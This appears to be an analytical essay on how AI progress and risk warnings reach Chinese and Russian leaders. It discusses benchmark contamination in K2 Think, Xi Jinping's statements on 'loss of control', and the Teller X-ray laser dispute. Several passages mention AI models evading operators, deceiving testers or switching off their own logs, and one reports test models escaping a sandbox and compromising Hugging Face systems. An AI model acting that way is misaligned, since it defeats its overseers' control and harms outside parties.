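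Staff can also prepare the surroundings for a demonstration. Vedyakhin told Reuters that he was tired of watching dancing robots at AI events and had asked his staff for one that could lay tiles. He said it works well only on a surface that people have prepared perfectly beforehand. Vedyakhin disclosed this limitation, but an official could show the robot to a ruler on a prepared floor without mentioning it.

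A demonstration also would not reveal whose technology a system uses. Kohanets reports in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at "Traditional Values"* that the first AI assistant for Russian officials to be listed on the national software register ran on open-source tools from American developers. Using those tools is not improper, but a minister watching the assistant draft a letter could not have known that it relied on them.

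One proven fraud in China relied on a demonstration. In February 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented Hanxin 1 as an advanced Chinese-designed chip. Well-known experts praised it, and government bodies gave his projects more than 100 million yuan. In January 2006 an anonymous message on a university forum accused him of buying Motorola chips and having workers sand off the name and print his own. That May, after an official investigation, the university dismissed Chen and announced that he had committed serious fraud. The investigators found that Hanxin 1 could not perform the fingerprint recognition and music playback he had claimed for it.

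The experts in Shanghai watched what Chen chose to show them, and his fraud lasted three years. Perón's commission brought its own instruments and needed only days to establish that Richter's fusion reactor did not work. The Chinese state did admit Chen's embarrassing fraud and punish it, but only after an anonymous accuser came forward and the money was gone.

### K2 Think in Abu Dhabi

On September 9, 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company G42 released K2 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that reasons step by step. The developers said it matched or beat models more than 20 times larger. They openly stated that they had built it on Qwen, and they published the model and much of its training data.

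Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, used this material to write a critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). K2 Think's developers had compared it with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on four mathematics tests. The table shows the percentages they reported.

| Test | Questions | K2 Think | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
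| AIME 2025 | 30 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 173 | 60.7 | 57.8 |
| All questions together | 263 | 68.0 | 67.2 |

K2 Think's overall lead of 0.8 points is about two questions out of 263. The lead depends on Omni-MATH-Hard, which supplies two thirds of the questions. If the four tests had counted equally, GPT-OSS would have led 78.5 to 76.6.

Omni-MATH-Hard was also the most contaminated test. The ETH researchers compared its text with K2 Think's training data and found at least 87 of the 173 questions there. K2 Think's lead on this test was only about five questions. The researchers also found about 22 percent of a programming test's questions in the training data.

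The developers had also tested the two models under different conditions. For each question, a helper model first wrote K2 Think a plan. K2 Think then produced three answers, and the helper picked the best. GPT-OSS had no plan and only one attempt. According to the developers' own figures, this help raised K2 Think's score on HMMT from about 66 to 74. The ETH researchers objected that the helper could be of any size, so the result did not show what a model with 32 billion parameters could do. They added that the developers had run GPT-OSS on its medium setting, although it reasons better on high.

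The ETH researchers tested K2 Think under the same conditions as other models and found it competent but well below GPT-OSS 120B. It did not match even the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS.

The contamination and the unequal conditions are firm findings, because anyone can check them against what the developers published. It is less certain how much the leaked questions raised the score, since K2 Think would have solved some of them anyway. The leak doesn't prove bad faith, because laboratories train on large collections that other people have compiled, and test questions can end up in them unnoticed. But the developers did know about the planning and the three attempts, because they described both in their technical report.

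In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own base model instead of Qwen. It also published more of the training material, which makes exaggeration riskier because critics can sooner find test questions that leaked into the training data. A laboratory that mainly wanted to hide weak results would probably publish less. The university may want to please the ruler, but it also wants to recruit foreign researchers, who can judge a technical report for themselves.

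### Chinese models

The accusation against Huawei, a private Chinese company with strong state support, is much less firm. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen instead of training it from scratch. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu wrote that the team had copied rivals' models under pressure to catch up.

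Huawei's laboratory denied this, saying it had developed and trained Pangu Pro on its own Ascend chips, without building on another company's model, and had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. Defenders of Huawei objected that the group's method also finds high correlations between models that nobody suspects of copying. Nobody has publicly settled whether the claim is true. If it is, Huawei built Pangu on Qwen, as Yandex and T-Bank did with their models, but unlike them did not disclose it.

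Outside tests have confirmed that the best Chinese models are strong. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs the same tests on every model, has repeatedly ranked Chinese models at or near the top of those anyone can download. Russian developers' choice to build on Qwen is further evidence, since they could have used any open model. In January 2025, The Moscow Times cited a technical blog in which GigaChat's makers called Qwen nearly unusable in Russian, but eighteen months later Qwen was the most popular foreign model on Yandex's platform.

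The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them behind American ones on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model completed over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The Commerce Department wants American companies to win, which may have influenced its choice of tests. Still, it is plausible that the gap is wider on long practical tasks than on exam questions, because developers can prepare a model for an exam more easily.

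Some Chinese practitioners say much the same about their own work. In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

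Ren said this on the front page of a newspaper that Xi Jinping's officials read. He may have hoped to discourage further American sanctions by making Huawei look harmless. A modest claim also keeps expectations low, as the ratchet effect predicts. Whatever his motive, Chinese leaders could learn that the chips were behind without a secret briefing.

### Hype, money and the regime

Commercial motives are enough to explain many of these cases. T-Bank used Qwen because it was cheap, and K2 Think's developers chose a flattering comparison, as American laboratories sometimes do. A company that wants customers or investors has reasons to exaggerate under any government, and we can't tell from a few cases in three countries how much an autocratic ruler adds to the exaggeration.

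Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's weakness on a small circle holding political power. He calls GigaChat a niche product, mainly for the state sector, and argues that regimes with such concentrated power are destined for technological stagnation. Power is also highly concentrated in China, yet its laboratories are close to the frontier, which counts against this argument. Money is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. According to bne IntelliNews, four American companies planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, while all Russian buyers of AI hardware together had at most $2.5 billion. The American figure is more than 250 times as large, although it includes spending on things other than AI.

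Kiselev's argument is also about the quality of the models, and a laboratory can describe a weak model honestly. The regime seems to have more effect on who is allowed to check a laboratory's claims. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips* describes a closed AI centre at Moscow State University that involves Katerina Tikhonova, whom it identifies as Putin's daughter. It reports that the project excludes most of the university's scientists, including the computing specialists who assembled its first three supercomputers. If so, the project shuts out the people best able to notice an exaggerated claim. A private company can also keep critics out, but it usually cannot have a ministry certify its product and then require government agencies to use it.

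The laboratories made all these claims to the public, to customers or to other researchers. Putin may hear a more or less favourable account in private. His remark about three countries could mean that his advisers mislead him, or that he knows the truth and prefers to encourage investors. In another TASS report of the April meeting, he more cautiously called Russia one of a few countries with this expertise.

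Someone close to Putin has certainly heard the less cheerful version. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, reports that Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff and one of the two officials in charge of the presidential AI commission, spoke at the same conference as Gref in September. Gref said that Russia was six months behind China and would probably stay behind. Oreshkin said that larger models were approaching certain limits and that how people used a model mattered far more. He may be right. If he passed on both Gref's assessment and his own view, Putin heard about the lag along with a reason not to worry about it.

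## What Chinese and Russian leaders have been told about AI risk

Outsiders can only guess what Oreshkin tells Putin about AI. They know a little more about what experts tell Xi Jinping, because the Chinese Communist Party publishes summaries of some of their briefings. Each summary includes the expert's name and the main points of Xi's reply, but not what the expert said. The summaries are therefore good evidence of which dangers Xi will mention in public, but only indirect evidence of which ones he has heard about.

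### How a warning can reach Xi

The best-known channel is the Politburo's study session. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Under Xi, sessions have taken place roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with technology, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023.

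According to an anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, officials choose the expert for these sessions and work with him until the lecture suits Xi's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The writer concludes that the sessions usually serve to announce the leader's views and seldom change them.

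An expert who wanted to tell Xi that a Chinese model had evaded its operators would therefore have to tell party officials first. If officials had a 30 percent chance of cutting the warning at each of three rehearsals, it would survive all three only 34 percent of the time. But if it did survive, officials would have approved it, so the expert would run less risk in delivering it.

Senior scientists can also write to the leadership. The 863 Program, a large state research programme, began after four of them wrote to Deng Xiaoping in 1986. News agencies and research institutes write "internal reference" reports, which only officials may read. Such letters and reports could be blunter than a rehearsed lecture, but the public cannot tell how often, if ever, they have discussed loss of control over AI.

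Some experts advise the government regularly. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and has lectured at three study sessions on other subjects. He is also one of the experts in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and his colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government.

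Unlike the British and American institutes, the association does not appear to test models itself. Several of its members do, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The association can warn the State Council about AI in general, but to warn it about a particular model, the association would have to rely on its members' tests or on what the developer disclosed.

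China's leaders also hear from AI companies directly. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, model developers are in regular informal contact with regulators. One of its contributors points out that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. Liang, for example, could describe his model's faults to Xi better than almost anyone, but he would also be among those who lose the most if Xi restricted it.

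### Zheng Nanning's lecture

On April 25, 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University had led its first session on the subject in October 2018. Xinhua's summary covers Zheng's lecture in two sentences, reporting that he explained the topic and made suggestions, and that the members listened and held a discussion. The rest is about Xi's speech.

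Most of the speech, as summarised, concerned chips, software, data and the use of AI in industry, but one paragraph dealt with danger. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Official documents of this kind usually give safety a sentence or two, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows AI safety in China, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*.

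Another of the specialists, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, noted that the summary had little to do with recent AI. It did not mention large language models, reasoning models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities). Wagner and Zhou added that it described no specific way AI might cause harm. They thought it plausible that the session had covered the most serious risks, but could not confirm this.

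Zheng's research and public remarks give a few clues to what he might have said. He works on computer vision and has rarely discussed large models in public, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk reports that Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology has sometimes caused disasters for humanity. He has urged scientists not to spread hype or belittle real advances. He has said that pressure to produce results makes researchers feel "like ants on a hot wok" and choose less ambitious projects.

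Zheng could therefore have warned the Politburo about both danger and exaggeration. But party officials chose him and vetted his lecture, so his opinions may be better evidence of what they thought Xi wanted to hear than of what Xi learned. Gao Wen has also written about danger, in a paper on protecting against the risks of AGI. He published it in 2021 but lectured the Politburo in 2018, so the paper is weak evidence of what he told them.

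Xi's new phrases suggest that someone had influenced him or his speechwriters. At a summit in Paris two months earlier, the new safety association had circulated a document proposing "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. ChinaTalk's writer thinks Xi's wording echoes it. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 guidelines on AI ethics and in a national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025, so the speechwriters could have taken his wording from the plan without reading anything about AI catastrophes.

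Xi also called AI an "international public good". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced this phrase to an international statement that Chinese scientists had helped to write. A report led by Xue Lan used the term for AI safety, because every country gains when one of them prevents a disaster. But Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, which China would help poorer countries to obtain. If he did take the phrase from the scientists, he used it to promote Chinese technology and left out their argument about danger.

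### Xi's statements from 2018 to 2026

Xi's language about AI risk has become stronger and more specific since 2018.

| Date | Occasion | What Xi said about danger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session on AI | AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | New risks include loss of control of technology |
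| July 8, 2026 | Speech to scientists in Beijing | AI's "double-edged sword" effect is increasingly apparent |
| July 17, 2026 | World AI Conference in Shanghai | AI must stay "always under human control" |

Li Qiang used similar words in June 2026, warning that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

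The January session is the most useful of these occasions for studying how officials edit what Xi says, because there are two versions of his speech. In the official summary, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates, he tells officials only to "guard against related risks". The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech itself four months later, and in it Xi named the risks as loss of control of technology, ethical failures and misuse of data.

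The summary also left out Xi's remark that China had quite a few weaknesses in these industries and his warning to local governments not to burn money on fashionable projects. It kept his call for a society that encourages innovation but cut the part about tolerating failure. It also dropped his comment that leaders who do not understand new technology are like the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. Its writers seem to have removed unwelcome remarks of several kinds, or just shortened the speech, so they need not have been hiding AI risk in particular.

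The same thing happened on a smaller scale in July. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* translates Xi's speech to scientists, which uses the phrase "double-edged sword" in the last of its six points. The phrase is missing from the official Chinese summary and from the English report, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). But this time the party released the full text at once, and Hubei Daily (2026) printed it with the summary the next morning, so the omission was not an attempt to keep the phrase secret.

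The party has published only a summary of the speech at the April 2025 session. If officials could reduce "loss of control" to "related risks" in January 2026, they could also have left a mention of language models or AGI out of that summary nine months earlier. The absence of these topics from the summary is therefore poor evidence that nobody raised them.

Specialists disagree about how much the stronger language means. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) argues that Xi has shifted from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong. This reads a lot into one metaphor, the double-edged sword, which implies benefits as well as dangers. Zheng had used the same metaphor, but it is too common to show that Xi got it from him.

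The Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), was more explicit. In it, Xi promised to keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls this Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she says he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does see one sign that he might be worried about the models themselves. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design.

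Xi may also have been trying to impress foreigners. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead them on AI. One of ChinaTalk's contributors compares the Shanghai speech to Xi's defence of open trade at Davos in 2017, after which China used trade to pressure South Korea, Japan and Australia. Diplomacy is a less convincing explanation for the January speech, which Xi gave to the Politburo behind closed doors. Officials could have added the words about loss of control before *Qiushi* printed that speech. If they did not, Xi used this language with his own colleagues six months before he used it in Shanghai.

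### Scientists who warn in public

Chinese scientists have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group in the late 2010s. In 2023 several prominent Chinese researchers, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a short international statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, became a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from several countries discuss catastrophic risks.

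State publications have printed similar warnings. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a journal run by the party's main newspaper that the government should treat existential risks from AI as a national security issue. According to AI Safety in China, he also warned against giving systems that nobody fully understands a role in commanding nuclear weapons. The next month, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry wrote that people could use AI to design biological weapons.

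These warnings do not seem to have harmed the scientists' careers. Yao and Xue Lan both gained a more prominent platform through the safety association, and Xi sent Yao a personal letter of high praise. Xi could have admired Yao solely for training many of China's best computer scientists, but the letter does show that Yao had not lost Xi's favour by speaking about catastrophic risk. ChinaTalk's writer thinks that Xi's chosen experts resemble Hinton and Bengio more than LeCun.

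Yao and his colleagues have mostly discussed AI in general, so their warnings embarrass no particular company or ministry. Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom the authorities punished in January 2020, had described patients in one city. Yao and his colleagues are also famous, and Sakharov's standing protected him even when Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other scientists. A young engineer who announced that a state laboratory's newest model had switched off its own log would be accusing someone in particular and would lack that protection.

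In March 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a new draft of a model AI law. It would forbid retaliation against people who report serious dangers or deliberately distorted safety assessments, and would require government departments to set up channels for such reports. In Levitt and Snyder's terms, this would lower the penalty for delivering bad news early. The drafters seem to have thought that laboratories might falsify their assessments and punish employees who reported it. The draft is an expert recommendation, not an official bill.

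### What the laboratories disclose

Chinese companies have said much less about catastrophic risk than these scientists have. In April 2025 Alibaba and a state standards institute published a report on language models with a long chapter on safety. It describes how Alibaba adapted training data to Chinese regulations and had teams attack models before release to find weaknesses. Alibaba also keeps a library of approved answers to common questions and screens other answers for forbidden content. AI Safety in China called the chapter unusually open, but noted that it was mostly about compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

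A company that treats safety as compliance may hide nothing and still tell the government little about loss of control. If regulators require 1,000 test questions about forbidden content and none about whether a model evades its operators, the company can report every result honestly and officials will learn nothing about evasion. The company also has no reason to pay for extra tests that might delay its product. Regulators can fix this more easily than they can stop deliberate lying, because they only have to require different tests.

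In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials still seemed to be asking for few safety tests of AI models. A ChinaTalk contributor wrote in July that the government did not appear to check new models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and noted that two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, had recently released powerful models without visible scrutiny. Officials may have examined the models privately, since informal contacts leave few public traces. Reuters reported on July 7 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

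A company can also describe a real precaution in a misleading way. Suppose it removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90 to 80 percent. If the company's previous model scored 30 percent, it could truthfully tell a minister that it had cut the new model's hacking skills by about a tenth, and he would not guess that they had more than doubled since the last version.

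University researchers have been more willing to publish faults. In April 2025 a team from China and Singapore tested five open models that reason about both text and images. They reported that users could trick these models into unsafe answers 37 percent more often than the simpler models they were built on. Because the researchers did not own the models, they could publish as a discovery a result that would have been bad news for a laboratory that had built one of them.

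### Russia

Russian leaders have said less in public about losing control of AI. Putin has called for an assessment of the technology's risks, and his new commission must analyse "key risks and threats", a phrase broad enough that it could include both unemployment and foreign spying. Russian policy mostly addresses political risks. The planned benchmark for models in state systems, for example, measures agreement with traditional values.

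Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, has criticised the 2026 law on sovereign models for ignoring security. She now heads a company that sells protection against data leaks, so stricter rules could bring her customers. Her incentive is much like that of a security official who wants a bigger role for his service. Her criticism, like Rosneft's, shows that well-connected Russians can complain in public about the government's handling of AI. But information security is mainly about protecting systems from other people, so her criticism is not evidence that anyone has told Putin about the risk of losing control of AI.

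The lack of Russian warnings may be due to sincere belief rather than fear. Xiaomeng Lu says that Chinese decision-makers gave the safety of large models a low priority while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and became more concerned as the gap closed. Russian models are still well behind, so Putin's advisers may regard loss of control as a problem for other countries. If so, they overlook that several Russian companies have built their models on Qwen. A model that starts from another's weights can inherit its faults as well as its abilities, and engineers who did not do the original training may find those faults harder to explain.

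### Whether the warnings get through

The Chinese evidence counts against the simplest silence hypothesis, that nobody dares to tell the ruler about a catastrophic danger. Scientists have discussed such dangers openly, the party has given some of these scientists access to the leadership, and Xi has used their vocabulary. But officials may be passing on only the dangers that match Xi's existing concern with political control and security.

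Statements by China's security minister provide some support for this second reading. According to AI Safety in China, Chen Yixin, who held the post in April 2025, wrote that AI was developing explosively and increasing technological risks, and that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop others from catching up. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that in September 2026 the minister listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. As the theory would predict, a security official chose dangers that make his own ministry important. But he also repeated the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", and the six risks may not all be political.

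Xi's public statements can't easily show whether scientists' warnings reached him in full or officials passed on only what suited his concerns, because he would probably mention loss of control in either case. To use invented figures, suppose the chance that he would mention it publicly is 80 percent if he received the full warnings, 60 percent if he received a selection, and 10 percent if nobody warned him. If all three possibilities were equally likely beforehand, his statements would make them 53, 40 and 7 percent likely. The statements are therefore much better evidence against complete silence than against selective reporting.

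Even the 7 percent may be too low, since Xi could have learned about loss of control from foreigners. AI safeguards came up at his summit with Donald Trump in May 2026, for example. If there were a 30 percent chance that he would mention the danger without a warning from his own experts, complete silence from them would be 18 percent likely.

The subject of a warning may matter less than whom it embarrasses. Xi has publicly acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, as well as wasted research money and scientific misconduct, so these subjects are not forbidden. But he described them as general problems and did not blame any laboratory by name. No public document shows anyone telling him that a particular Chinese model had escaped its operators' control in a test, or advising him to delay a model for that reason. Pan and Chen found a similar pattern in the Chinese prefecture they studied,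 where officials passed on far fewer complaints about their own government than about others.

This lack of specific warnings could have an innocent cause. Perhaps no Chinese laboratory has seen a serious incident, or engineers have dealt with each one without needing the leadership's help. A specific report would also be more likely to stay secret than a general one, because publishing it would reveal a Chinese product's weaknesses to foreign rivals.

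Records of private briefings could help historians determine how much Xi was told about AI risk. If Zheng's lecture contained concrete examples of models deceiving their testers, Xi knew much more than the summary suggests. Drafts from Zheng's rehearsals would be even more useful, because they would show what party officials asked him to add, soften or remove. Historians could also compare a laboratory's internal test results with its report to the ministry and the ministry's report to Xi. If evasion appeared in the first document, became "a reliability issue" in the second and was missing from the third, the laboratory had softened the warning and the ministry had removed it. If all three described it plainly and the company released the model anyway, Xi had received the warning and decided to accept the risk.

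## Comparison with democracies and private companies

A warning can also weaken on its way to an elected president, so even a complete set of Xi's briefings would not show how much of the weakening was due to autocracy. Judging that requires comparing them with how scientists and companies report to democratic governments. The best-known argument that the type of regime matters is about China.

### The argument that China is the likelier source of a disaster

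Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), when both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. They begin with Chernobyl, an obscure Soviet power station where a flawed reactor design, the operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling" caused the Cold War's worst nuclear catastrophe. They fear that an AI disaster could start in China in a similar way.

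In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said she thought the causes reinforce one another. Developers in China take risks that Americans would avoid, and the state handles the resulting crises badly, then suppresses discussion of them. The public never learns what went wrong, so it stays enthusiastic and does not demand more caution. She cited a survey in which about 80 percent of Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35 percent of Americans. She added that the authorities had harassed or detained people who warned about SARS, COVID-19 and HIV in blood transfusions, so anyone thinking of speaking up would expect a severe backlash and little effect.

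Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the argument in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They gave three reasons to expect an AI catastrophe to start in China: the Communist Party's efforts to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. They added that countries take the greatest risks when they think they are slightly behind in a technology race.

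Of these reasons, censorship depends most on the type of regime. A private company in a democracy can be just as hasty, and a democracy that fell slightly behind would face the same pressure to take risks. Censorship deprives a ruler of newspapers that might report what his officials leave out, though it does not always keep rulers ignorant. In January 2020, for example, China's national health officials banned the publication of findings that they already had.

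### Replies to the argument

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, describes a more cautious China in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's host says China requires companies to test consumer AI products before release, which he considers stronger than any American requirement but roughly equal to what the leading American companies do anyway. Chinese national standards also name loss of control as a risk, and Concordia has counted about 31 Chinese research groups that have published several papers on AI safety.

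Tse offers another explanation for Chinese optimism. His parents were born around the 1960s, and in their lifetime China's income per person has grown more than 140-fold. People who have seen such growth may trust new technology even without censorship.

Tse advises Chinese government bodies and works with Chinese laboratories, which gives him unusual knowledge but also a reason to be diplomatic. The testing rule he describes covers consumer products, so a laboratory might run a dangerous model internally without breaking the rule. ChinaTalk's contributor had also seen no signs of government tests for dangerous abilities. The rule is good evidence that China regulates AI, but weaker evidence that its officials would discover a model's most dangerous abilities.

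The party's fear of losing political control gives it its own reason to restrain AI, and Xi has spoken about the danger more and more directly. Kelley said in 2023 that few people in China were warning about AI, but prominent Chinese scientists have since done so without apparent harm to their careers.

Commercial competition has also led to accidents in the United States. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). This is close to the kind of accident that Drexel and Kelley feared. A single accident cannot show which country is more dangerous, but this one shows that an AI laboratory can lose control of a model even in a democracy, without state censorship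 or five-year plans.

### The X-ray laser

The United States also has a well-documented case of a scientist who gave its leaders an overly hopeful account of a weapon. In the 1980s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California wanted to build an X-ray laser by surrounding a nuclear bomb with thin metal rods. In the instant before the blast destroyed them, the rods would turn part of the bomb's energy into X-ray beams that could destroy enemy missiles. The laser became a central part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the missile-defence programme President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. The laser's main promoter was Edward Teller, who had led the development of the American hydrogen bomb and could speak to Reagan directly.

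*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, quotes Teller's letters. On December 22, 1983, he wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the work, drafted a correction within a week. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative", meaning less close, and to say that nobody had yet established a military use for the laser. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, arguing that Keyworth was a physicist himself and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

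A year later Teller made a much larger claim in a letter to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator. He wrote that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if the Soviets launched them within its view. This design, Super-Excalibur, existed mainly as a calculation and had never been tried in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely" and said that, at current funding, even the earlier Excalibur design would not reach its much lower brightness goal that century. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the reply, this time because it discussed budgets with an official outside the normal channel.

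Batzel did not silence Woodruff completely. In February 1985 Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail, but he left nothing in writing. He never got to correct what Teller had told Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and he did not reach William Casey, the CIA director. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed Casey that April, partly on the basis of test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

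Woodruff's reports were not always more cautious than Teller's. In January 1984 he told Keyworth and other officials that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, a claim at least as strong as Teller's. A year later he wrote in an internal draft that it was much too early to sell Super-Excalibur as anything more than a concept. From the version sent to the Department of Energy, GAO quotes only a milder remark that the physics might prove more difficult. So even Woodruff, the laboratory's main critic, seems to have softened a warning before sending it to the department.

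### How the dispute came out

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He later complained that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no assignments that would make him visible.

The public learned of the technical problems first. In November 1985 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that a faulty measuring device had produced false readings in earlier tests. The next month 30 members of Congress asked the defence secretary to postpone a $30 million test, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test*. A spokesman replied that the programme was going ahead. GAO (1986) found no "design flaw" in the instruments but reported many unresolved issues, and said that Livermore's own scientists had raised doubts about the accuracy of some data.

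Teller's letters became an issue two years later, when someone anonymously mailed Woodruff's complaint to a scientists' group that mostly opposed Star Wars. The group gave it to the newspaper, which published *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The mailing also included a memo in which a university official suggested steering Woodruff towards a complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The University of California ran Livermore for the government, so its officials had a reputation to protect. Within a week, George Brown, a Democratic congressman, asked GAO to investigate.

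GAO did not clearly vindicate Woodruff. It found that the laboratory's official statements, including Woodruff's own, were similar to most of Teller's, and that the scientists it asked disagreed on whether Teller had been accurate. GAO used the official statements as its standard and did not try to determine who was right, so the similarity could mean either that Teller was accurate or that the whole laboratory was too optimistic. The second explanation looks better on one point, because George Miller, Woodruff's successor, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

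Some officials tried to keep the argument private. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that Energy Secretary John Herrington said "I put my money on Dr. Teller" and told scientists to fight out such disputes inside the laboratory. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that in 1989 congressional investigators accused university lawyers of harassing staff during interviews, which the university denied. Another congressman demanded that GAO retract its report, calling it misleading and biased, but GAO refused.

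Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, writes that five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed said the agency had misrepresented them. He adds that Livermore later hired one of the investigators at a much higher salary. His essay is critical of the laboratory and relies on the papers of a professor who campaigned against it, but these details are specific enough to weaken confidence in GAO's findings. Meanwhile, further tests revealed more problems with the laser. The government cut the project's budget sharply in 1988 and cancelled the last planned test in 1992.

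### What democracy changed

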